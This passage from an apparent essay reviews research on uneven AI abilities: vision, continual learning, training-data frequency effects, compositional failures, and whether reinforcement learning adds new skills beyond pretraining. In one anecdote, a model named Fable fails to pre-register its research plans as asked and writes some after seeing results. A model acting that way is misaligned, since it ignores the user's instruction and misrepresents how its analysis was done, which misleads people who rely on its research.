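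Six Gemini models then took the study's own tests. The odds of a correct answer were about 52 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash. An increase that large would take a model from 50% correct to about 98%. Overall progress was large, but the figure pools all the tests, so it can't show whether the weakest abilities caught up.

The two sets of tests also give very different results for working memory. GPT-4 scored only two points out of ten for it in *A Definition of AGI*, while GPT-4 Turbo scored above the 99.9th percentile on the human test. This is probably partly because *A Definition of AGI* gives most of its working-memory points for sounds, images and video. The number of gaps a model has therefore depends partly on how researchers divide up its abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also uses ten faculties, but it would compare a system with a sample of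 people on each one. A system could fall below the median person on any of them, and the method does not single out novelty.

### Vision and lasting memory

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examine what it would take to gain the points that GPT-5 lost. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, helped create the framework that the article defends. They sort advances into three sizes: ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, and a change as large as the one that produced modern language models. They conclude that the hardest remaining problems are visual processing and continual learning.

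Khoja and Hiscott found rapid progress in vision alongside some very weak results. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. But on IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. They still expected ordinary engineering to be enough for both kinds of task.

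They also blame vision for most of the points GPT-5 lost on reasoning. Models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that uses visual patterns. Given written descriptions of the same problems, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. In another experiment, an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the models did much worse.

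If Khoja and Hiscott are right, some apparent failures at novel problems are failures to see the problem properly. The result with written descriptions is good evidence for this, but a description can also give away part of the answer, because the writer has to choose which features to mention, and noticing the relevant features is a large part of solving a visual puzzle. Khoja and Hiscott's explanation also does not cover the missing point for adaptation, since a sorting task with feedback can be given entirely in text.

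Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning is the one gap that ordinary engineering won't be enough to close. Both models scored zero on it because they don't change after training. Developers partly get around this by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as all of a company's code. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails once a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Khoja and Hiscott think a mid-sized breakthrough may solve the problem, and Khoja expects the other gaps to close within a few years too.

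### Jagged intelligence

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularized the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He meant that the same model could solve complex mathematical problems and still rank 9.11 above 9.9. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to improve together as they grow up. In late 2025 he partly explained the pattern by saying that models become especially strong near the kinds of task that suit reinforcement learning.

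Comparing two decimals is a very familiar task, so an AGI-lite system should get it right. Karpathy's account predicts failures on common tasks as well as rare ones, and it attributes the uneven profile to what developers can train for. His account overlaps with the coverage thesis but doesn't single out novelty.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested whether models' abilities rise together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single general factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer applied the same statistics to AI by treating each model as a test-taker. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among models from September 2024 onward, after reasoning models arrived, it accounted for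 64%.

This appears to support continuity for the earlier models and separate gaps for the later ones. But the later group had only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change. The high figure may simply be due to newer models being better at everything. The low figure could partly reflect tests that had become too easy, since models that all score near the maximum hardly differ. All four tests also use familiar kinds of problems, so Krakauer's figures can show whether knowledge and programming improve together, but not whether novel problem solving keeps up with them.

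Some summaries do make current systems look more like AGI-lite. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), rates them superhuman at reading and recalling information, and expert at programming tasks that take several hours and at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. "With known answers" excludes the problems on which AGI-lite systems would be weak.

### Taste and judgment

Ethan Mollick's use of the term "jagged AGI" has changed somewhat as models have improved. In the April 2025 passage that Willison quotes, Mollick's concern was that AI was unreliable in ways only an expert could detect. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain the jaggedness. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. After using Fable 5.2 before its release, he judged it "almost"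 there.

One of his tests involved a small USB keyboard with a knob, a joystick and a few light-up keys. He asked Fable to turn it into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its parts and wrote six playable games, all on the first try.

Fable did worse when he asked for an entertaining website about a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests. After he complained, Fable made a childish game about ringing bells. It also gave confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't noticed any of them itself.

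Mollick also asked Fable for original research on entrepreneurship. It chose a question, found the data and estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same percentage when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. He thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also didn't register its plans in advance, though he had asked it to, and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

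In these examples, Fable handled an undocumented device well but had trouble deciding what to leave out, which is part of any ordinary writing job. That is nearly the opposite of AGI-lite. The evidence is thin, though, because one enthusiastic user chose the tasks and judged most of the results. The keyboard task also involved programming, an area AI developers have concentrated on. Mollick himself was unsure whether the failures with the website came from the model's taste, his own taste or how he had phrased the request.

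He doesn't claim that these gaps will last. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, quotes him as wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long the phase will go on. The essay *Infinite midwit* is much more confident. It distinguishes problems with clear solutions from vague ones, such as how to live a good life, and claims that AI handles the vague ones no better than it did in 2022.

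This would be a single lasting gap, so it conflicts with the view that there are many. But it differs from the gap in AGI-lite, because questions about how to live are among the oldest. The essay cites AI's lifeless prose as evidence. Other readers may judge it differently, and without an agreed way to score the prose, nobody can be very confident about whether the gap has shrunk.

### Learning on the job

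In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, said his main reason for not expecting AGI very soon was that language models lack continual learning. He argued that employees are valuable largely because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements as they practice. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and expecting the next to play well after reading notes on what went wrong. He argued that nobody could learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

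Patel tried using models for routine work on his podcast, such as rewriting transcripts. They were passable, but he couldn't coach them to improve as he could a person. Some heavy users describe a similar problem. They find that a model does brilliant work once it has all the relevant information, including which approaches have already failed, but is bad at gathering that information itself. Someone who saw only the failures might attribute them to the novelty of the problems.

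Continual learning and novel problem solving are separate abilities in principle. A person with severe amnesia may solve a new puzzle and forget it by the next day. A system that remembered every conversation perfectly might still be unable to solve any unfamiliar problem. *A Definition of AGI* classifies working out a rule during a test as reasoning and retaining it afterwards as memory storage.

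They are much harder to separate in long projects. Scientists usually reach a new idea through months of small steps, in which each result changes what they try next. A model that kept forgetting what it learned from earlier results would probably fail, even if it were good at every step, and the failure would look like an inability to handle novelty. Written notes can help, as they did when Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the model has to pick the right things to write down.

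Two kinds of test would help to show whether models fail because they lack lasting memory or because a problem is new. Lack of memory can't explain failure at a short, unfamiliar puzzle that fits easily into one session, and novelty can't explain why a model does the same routine job for months without improving. Patel's transcripts are a small example of the second case. The answer affects how an AGI-lite stage would end. If poor memory causes most failures on hard novel problems, the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott hope for would remove much of both weaknesses at once. If models also fail at the short puzzles, better memory would leave them about as weak at novel problems as before.

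## Does performance follow the amount of training data?

The case for an AGI-lite stage depends on a model's skill falling steeply as problems get further from its training data. Researchers can look for this by checking whether the model is more accurate on problems for which it had more relevant training material.

Researchers outside the company that trained a model usually have to estimate how much of its training data covered a given task. Some have used the few models whose data is public. Others have compared common and rare versions of one task, or trained small models on data they generated themselves. Several of the best-known experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and the models they tested are now obsolete.

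### Common and rare numbers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested three models from the research group EleutherAI, all trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text. The researchers counted how often each whole number appeared in the Pile and then asked the models questions such as 23 × 18. They reasoned that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24.

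The largest model, GPT-J-6B, was more accurate on numbers that were more common in its training data, the Pile. After seeing a few solved examples, it got between 36% and 43% of the multiplications right, but its accuracy was 71 to 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth. For addition, where it got about 90% right, the gap was 15 to 17 points. Even the rarest tenth appeared in the Pile millions of times, so the model had many opportunities to learn about those numbers.

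The gap between common and rare numbers disappeared when GPT-J had eight examples in the prompt and had to convert decades into years, which only requires adding a zero. It answered 99.6% of these questions correctly. The model may have learned a rule that works for any number, or the questions may have been too easy for a difference to show.

Razeghi and colleagues did not claim that frequency caused the errors, because other differences between the numbers could explain them. For example, round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are common in ordinary text and are also easy to multiply. Separating the effect of rarity from that of difficulty requires tasks that are equally hard but differ in how common they are.

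### Ciphers and altered rules

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The same method decodes every shift, but some shifts are much more common online. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and message boards conventionally use 13.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages encoded with each of the 25 possible shifts, telling it the shift and showing it an example each time. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It is hard to see how a shift of 2 could be more difficult than both 1 and 3, so these results are much better evidence than the arithmetic results that rarity itself was the problem.

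Even so, GPT-4 was not always more accurate on more common shifts. In the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, 13 was by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on 1 or 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents from that web text.

GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was likely English text. It decoded 51% of messages whose answers were ordinary sentences, but only 13% when the answers were jumbled words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In one message with a shift of 12, the hidden sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," guessing from context even though it had been given everything it needed to decode the message exactly.

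*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models, including GPT-4, on 11 familiar tasks with altered rules. For example, the models had to add in bases other than 10, use a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Simpler questions, such as which number follows another in base 9, checked whether the models had understood the change. The models did consistently worse under the altered rules, though usually better than chance. In some cases, their accuracy at addition fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

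The models again did better on the more common alterations. All of them added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 solved examples narrowed the gap between its accuracy under the normal and altered rules but didn't close it. Models that did well under the normal rules generally did well under the altered ones too, so some of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues therefore hold that a model can both reason and recite, in varying proportions.

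Wu and colleagues also admit that they couldn't always keep the difficulty constant. For example, base 11 requires an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note from a familiar tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. People might also do worse on the altered tasks, at least when rushed. The researchers hypothesize that people would manage with enough time.

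The disguised block puzzles mentioned earlier had a more serious version of this problem. Researchers renamed the actions and relations, so that one object might "feast" another, and in a harsher version they used random strings of letters and digits. Even the largest models of the time then solved almost none of the puzzles. Renaming the actions should not affect a planner that follows only the logic. But as *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* points out, the new wording clashed with ordinary English, and the random strings would have been nearly incomprehensible to a person too. Unfamiliar names that still fit English grammar would have made a fairer test.

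### Reasoning models and harder versions

The cipher group also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, the model that improved on the disguised block puzzles. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that it scored about as well on rare versions of five tasks as on common ones. For example, its accuracy at forming acronyms was 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second. Earlier models had done much worse with the second letter.

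The difference came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. With ordinary lists of words, o1-preview sorted about as well in reverse alphabetical order as in alphabetical order. When every word began with *i*, so it had to compare at least the second letters, it did substantially better at alphabetical order, the more common task. It also decoded 92% of cipher messages with the most likely answers but only 47% of those with the least likely.

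Rarity may therefore reduce a model's performance only slightly on easy tasks but substantially on tasks near the limit of its ability. If so, each generation of models would seem to overcome the problem on old tests, but it would reappear on harder ones. This would hinder work on unsolved problems, which are usually both unfamiliar and hard. The evidence is slight, however, because it comes from two tasks and a model released in 2024.

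### A model that fails on the easiest puzzles

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, used the puzzle to train a small language model while knowing exactly what its training data contained.

He first turned the puzzle into a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty space and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of each "sentence" describe the starting board. The moves follow, each written as the number of the tile that slides, and a full stop shows that the puzzle is finished. If only tile 15 is out of place and the space is beside it, the whole solution is "15" and a full stop.

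Bhatia then chose a million starting boards at random and had a conventional algorithm solve each one. The model's only training was to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences, and nobody gave it the rules.

The model learned to solve 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. It made exactly the same moves as the algorithm on 2,996 of 3,000 boards that were not in its training data. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on two. The model could not have achieved this result by memorization, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the training data covered about one in ten million of them.

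Bhatia next gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. When he gave it a board that was already in order, it should have written a full stop, but it started making moves and failed in the same way. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

This is because random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards probably contained none. The model played almost perfectly on the kinds of boards it had seen often, and its accuracy dropped sharply as the boards became easier and therefore rarer.

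The experiment shows that a gap in the training data can cause failure on its own. Difficulty can't explain this failure, because the rare boards are the easy ones, which a person who could solve the hard boards would find trivial.

It also shows how hard it is to measure the amount of relevant training data. Every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from the end, so in one sense the model had seen such boards a million times. But it had seen them only at the end of long solutions, and had probably never seen a sentence that started with one. Someone counting the relevant examples could reasonably get a million or zero.

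A large commercial model was trained on text about sliding puzzles and can write a program to solve one, so Bhatia's result doesn't predict that it would fail on an easy board. The result still matters for testing such models, because a high score on hard problems is weak evidence of how a model will do on easy problems that arise in a different way.

### Missing combinations

The second degree of novelty is a new combination of known methods, and small models have done badly at it in some experiments. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and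 the models learned to write out the intermediate result before the answer.

The models scored 100% on combinations that were in their training data. In another test, the training data included three of the four possible combinations of two operations and left out moving the first letter to the end twice. Both operations appeared many times in the data, each in first and second place, but the models solved only 0.01% of the problems that used the missing combination. They wrote the correct intermediate result and then gave a wrong answer, apparently because they were following the most similar combination from training.

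In another test, the models had to apply the two operations in the reverse of the order they had learned. They always reached the right answer but never wrote the right intermediate result, so scoring only the answers would have missed the mistake. The order doesn't affect the answer here, so the models could follow the order they had learned and still be correct.

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and sometimes added or removed letters to get back to four. But the models quickly learned a missing combination when Zhao and colleagues trained them further on data in which about 0.015% of the examples showed it.

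Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem that links error to the distance between the training data and the test. In simplified form, it states that with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

*B* is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ measures how different the two sets of problems are, from 0 if they follow the same distribution to 1 if they have no overlap. The theorem sets an upper limit on a model's error, so it can guarantee success on similar problems but can't show that a model must fail on different ones. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least *B*, so it no longer rules out any result. Any claim about entirely new kinds of problems therefore has to rest on the experiments alone.

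The blogger Sean Goedecke thinks the experiments are too artificial for broad conclusions about reasoning models. He argues, among other things, that reasoning probably requires language, which models trained only on strings of letters don't have. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained two existing language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the letter problems. This answers part of the objection, though the models were still learning an artificial task.

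Another weakness is that there are only two operations and three combinations to learn, so a model can do perfectly without learning the general rule of carrying out the given operations in order. With thousands of combinations, learning the rule might be easier than learning each combination separately. Large models train on far more varied material, so they may have learned more such rules.

The form of the training examples matters too. Suppose a model learns that Anna works for Acme and that Acme is based in Oslo. To say where Anna's employer is based, it has to look up Acme first and Oslo second. In the experiments in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), models that had learned to combine facts this way could often use a new fact in the first step straight away. When the new fact belonged in the second step, they found the equivalent of Acme but couldn't finish without either another long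 period of training or substantially more examples of the new facts and their combinations.

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) closed a gap of this kind without adding any of the missing combinations. They rewrote the individual facts so that each appeared in a position matching the second step of the lookup. Their small, GPT-2-like model could then combine facts that it had never seen combined. It already had the necessary information, but in a form it could not use for this purpose. Bhatia's model had a similar problem with boards it had seen only at the end of a solution. A shortage of examples can therefore look worse than it is, and arranging the data better might sometimes help as much as adding more.

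### Rare languages and long puzzles

The esoteric programming languages described earlier provide more recent evidence, from models released in 2025 and 2026. *EsoLang-Bench* estimates how rare each language is by counting the public GitHub projects tagged with its name. The table compares these counts with the best score that any of the five tested models achieved by any method.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
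|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Scores are far lower in the esoteric languages than in Python, but within the esoteric group they hardly follow the number of tagged projects. Befunge-98 has far fewer projects than Brainfuck and a higher score. Shakespeare has the fewest projects and still beats Whitespace. The correlation between the rankings by score and by project count is 0.1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Five languages are too few to rule out a relationship, and tags are a crude measure of what a model has read, but if scores simply rose with the amount of training data, the rankings should agree more closely.

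The kinds of error fit the data explanation somewhat better. In the three languages with the fewest projects, not counting Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually failed to write a valid program. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid, and wrong results were the more common problem. It often identified roughly what the program had to do but made mistakes translating that into the language's few instructions.

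That translation would be hard for people as well. Sharma and Chopra say the languages they tested are rare and difficult by design, and they consider the difficulty more important. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which makes even simple programs laborious. The models were given the full documentation, and three solved examples raised their scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with a 2025 experiment by Michael Wang and colleagues on languages derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy in one of them, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%, perhaps because the models could build on what they knew about Python.

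A stronger test would pair each rare language with a common one that is equally awkward to write. If researchers invented a language for the test, as suggested earlier, they could also make it easy to learn, so that difficulty could not plausibly explain a failure.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple, found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles passed a certain level of complexity. The models included OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 and Gemini, according to Tangermann's *Frontier AI Models Are Getting Stumped by a Simple Children’s Game*. The paper's best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, is hard but not obscure. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

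Many programming courses teach the puzzle's standard solution, so length explains the collapse better than unfamiliarity does. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 moves for eight discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that must list every move can reach its output limit even if it has learned the method. Small error rates also compound, as in the 15-step example earlier. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the eight-disc puzzle about 77% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle about 36% of the time.

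*When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* acknowledges that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, replies that an AGI should combine human strengths with the reliability of machines, and that human mistakes don't excuse a computer that can't do arithmetic. This is a fair standard for AGI, but a system that knows the method and loses its place after 500 moves is unreliable, which is a different weakness from AGI-lite's difficulty with novel problems.

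### What a dose-response relation would show

Experiments that control the training data are good evidence that missing examples can cause failures. The cipher results show that the effect also occurred in a large commercial model, at least in 2023. It is much less clear how strongly performance depends on the amount of training data in current models, because outsiders don't know what those models were trained on, and the rare tasks they choose are often difficult too.

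If researchers varied only the number of training examples of a task and accuracy rose, they would know that the examples caused the improvement and how many a developer needed. They still could not tell whether the model was a shallow imitator or a good learner, because people also improve with practice. Chollet's measure of intelligence depends on how quickly accuracy rises as examples are added.

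AGI-lite depends especially on the start of the curve, where a model has seen no examples of a task but a great many of other tasks. We can't infer how well it does there from results for rare tasks, because even a rare task may have a thousand examples, and a model may behave quite differently with none. It might fail completely, as the small models did on the missing combination, or it might apply a more general method.

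The answer also depends on what counts as an example. Ruis and colleagues suggested in 2024 that when models reason, they draw on general procedures found in documents as well as stored answers. A page that explains how to calculate the slope of a line is relevant to every line, including ones nobody has drawn. If models learn from such pages, counting only the documents that contain a particular problem greatly underestimates the amount of relevant training data. Training data could still cover a problem nobody has posed well if its solution uses procedures that people have written down.

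This supports the earlier argument that models can do a lot by recombining what people have published. It helps less with the fourth degree of novelty, where the solution requires a concept or method that no document describes.

Some gaps could close soon after someone noticed them. Zhao and colleagues' models needed very few examples to learn a missing combination, and developers could easily add some nearly solved boards to the training data for the 15-puzzle. But nobody can write worked examples for an unsolved problem, so the model would have to find a solution through its own attempts.

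## Does reinforcement learning go beyond the training data?

Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on its own attempts, has gone beyond human examples before. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. If RL likewise gives language models methods they lacked after pretraining, they won't be limited to what the pretraining data covers, and an AGI-lite stage could be short. But if RL only makes models more reliable at methods they already had, developers will have to supply new training for each new domain, and the stage could last.

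*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why RL may work differently for language than for Go. A language model has vastly more possible responses than a Go player has moves, so random exploration would almost never find a correct proof. RL for language models therefore starts from a pretrained model that already writes sensible text. This makes success possible but keeps the model's attempts close to what it learned in pretraining, because attempts that stray further are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

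### Measuring what a model could already do

To find out whether RL created an ability, researchers compare a model before and after the training. They give each version many attempts at every problem, because the earlier model might already solve a problem once in a hundred tries. They then compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

An estimate from exactly *k* attempts is noisy. Researchers instead generate a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then calculate how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include a success:

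pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and one is correct. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five attempts, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them leave out the correct one. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. Researchers average pass@*k* over all the problems in a test.

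If RL raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model could already solve the problems and now solves them more often. If pass@256 rises too, the model is solving problems that it practically never solved before. It is hard to show that a model could never have solved a problem, because even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof.

### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the models they started from caught up and generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table gives results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition-style mathematics problems that the researchers kept out of its RL training.

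| Stage of training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning (RL), the model's accuracy on one attempt nearly tripled, but the share of problems it could solve at all fell by about five percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

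AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts could guess some of them. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school-level word problems, and for five of six from the AIME. The programming results showed the same pattern, and guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

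They also examined distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every value of *k* they tried. This fits the coverage thesis well, because training on new worked solutions expanded the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not.

GRPO, a common RL method, helps explain the narrowing. The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 8% of the time, but 256 attempts contain one about 92% of the time. The problem therefore usually counts as solved at pass@256 but seldom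 contributes to training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that models trained with ordinary GRPO lost ability mainly on problems like this. They retained the rare solutions when training kept them close to their original behavior on those problems.

Newer models do not seem to change the picture much. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL-trained models with the models they had started from, which could already reason at length. Yang divided each improvement into three parts:

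- finishing more answers before the length limit
- being right more often in finished answers
- solving problems that the earlier model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts

After subtracting the reverse cases, the third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Failing eight times is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained models had solved. Only 3.5% held up as real gains. Yang gave the earlier models 56 more attempts on 121 of the problems, and they solved 87. This is one researcher's preprint, but it covers many models from different developers.

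### Evidence of new abilities

Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), a study of unusually long RL training. According to the summary of *ProRL* in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), prolonged RL can help a model solve some problems that the base model failed to solve even with extensive sampling. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, and found that when answers were limited to the length used in training, its entire gain on physics came from finishing more of them. That result doesn't refute the original claim, which was about a different model and different tasks.

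*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers some support for both sides. It examined 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The paper still concluded that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. They taught a model a set of text-changing functions with uninformative names, such as func_16. They then hid the definitions and asked for the result of applying one function to the output of another. RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. After RL on pairs, it could handle new pairs and longer chains than it had practiced. Training the model to imitate correct solutions did not produce this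 result. This may be relevant to the failures on missing combinations described earlier, because Zhao and colleagues' models also learned by imitation.

Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k studies found no new abilities because they used tasks the base models could already do. A blog post about their paper, also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that the gap between the models before and after RL closed on single functions as *k* grew, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but stayed wide on chains of three or more. The ability to chain functions also transferred to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model already had the basic skills for that game.

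Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model learned rules for replacing strings of letters, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, with a limit on the length of its answer. In the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time would exceed the limit.

Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the model solved 17.5% of them before RL, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After RL, it could solve problems in those groups within 16 attempts. It had found shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two rules above. Its pretraining data contained the separate steps but never the shortcut.

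The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, which had to simplify logic circuits. With 16 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the ordinary method. The starting model rarely solved any of them with 1,024 attempts per problem. On seven of nine circuits, the RL-trained model also correctly used a shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

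The length limit made these problems hard, so the starting model might have solved more of them with room for every step. Yang would count that part of the gain as finishing. But the shortcuts were new and reusable, like the lemmas that save mathematicians from repeating a proof. They belong to the second degree of novelty, new combinations of known methods, and are good evidence that RL can sometimes do more than choose among complete solutions the model already had.

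### What RL needs to get started

In other experiments, RL could not teach models to combine skills unless they had already seen some combinations. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had seen only single operations scored 0% on combinations of two, and RL did not help. A small amount of combined data in pretraining was enough for RL to work. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four text-changing functions. A warm-up on worked combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%.

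*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar need for examples and acknowledged that its results were in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started with a large pretrained model. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that such a model may already have learned patterns of combination from its pretraining text, and RL could then have strengthened them.

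Differences in how often models succeed at the start of training could explain many of the disagreements. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models could carry out every individual step reliably and still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests that there is a threshold. RL reinforced the model's existing habits when there were few successful groups of attempts, but with enough of them the model adopted a new kind of action and applied it more widely. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance, so a single training run could mislead researchers in either direction.

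The choice of practice problems therefore matters. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a model on word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations. RL on problems of that length improved the model's single-attempt accuracy on them but not its pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, also improved its pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20. The best choice of practice problems raised pass@128 by 42 percentage points, while practice on problems far beyond the model's ability brought no such gain.

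This suggests a way for a model to start from what its original data covers and move beyond it. Once the model has mastered problems at one level, developers can train it on slightly harder ones that are now within reach. *Frontier Learning* (2026) automated this process with a program that kept generating puzzles near the edge of the model's ability. On one task, the model scored 71.8, while the comparison methods stalled at 33.3. But the process requires intermediate problems and a way to check the answers, and both may be missing for an unsolved research problem.

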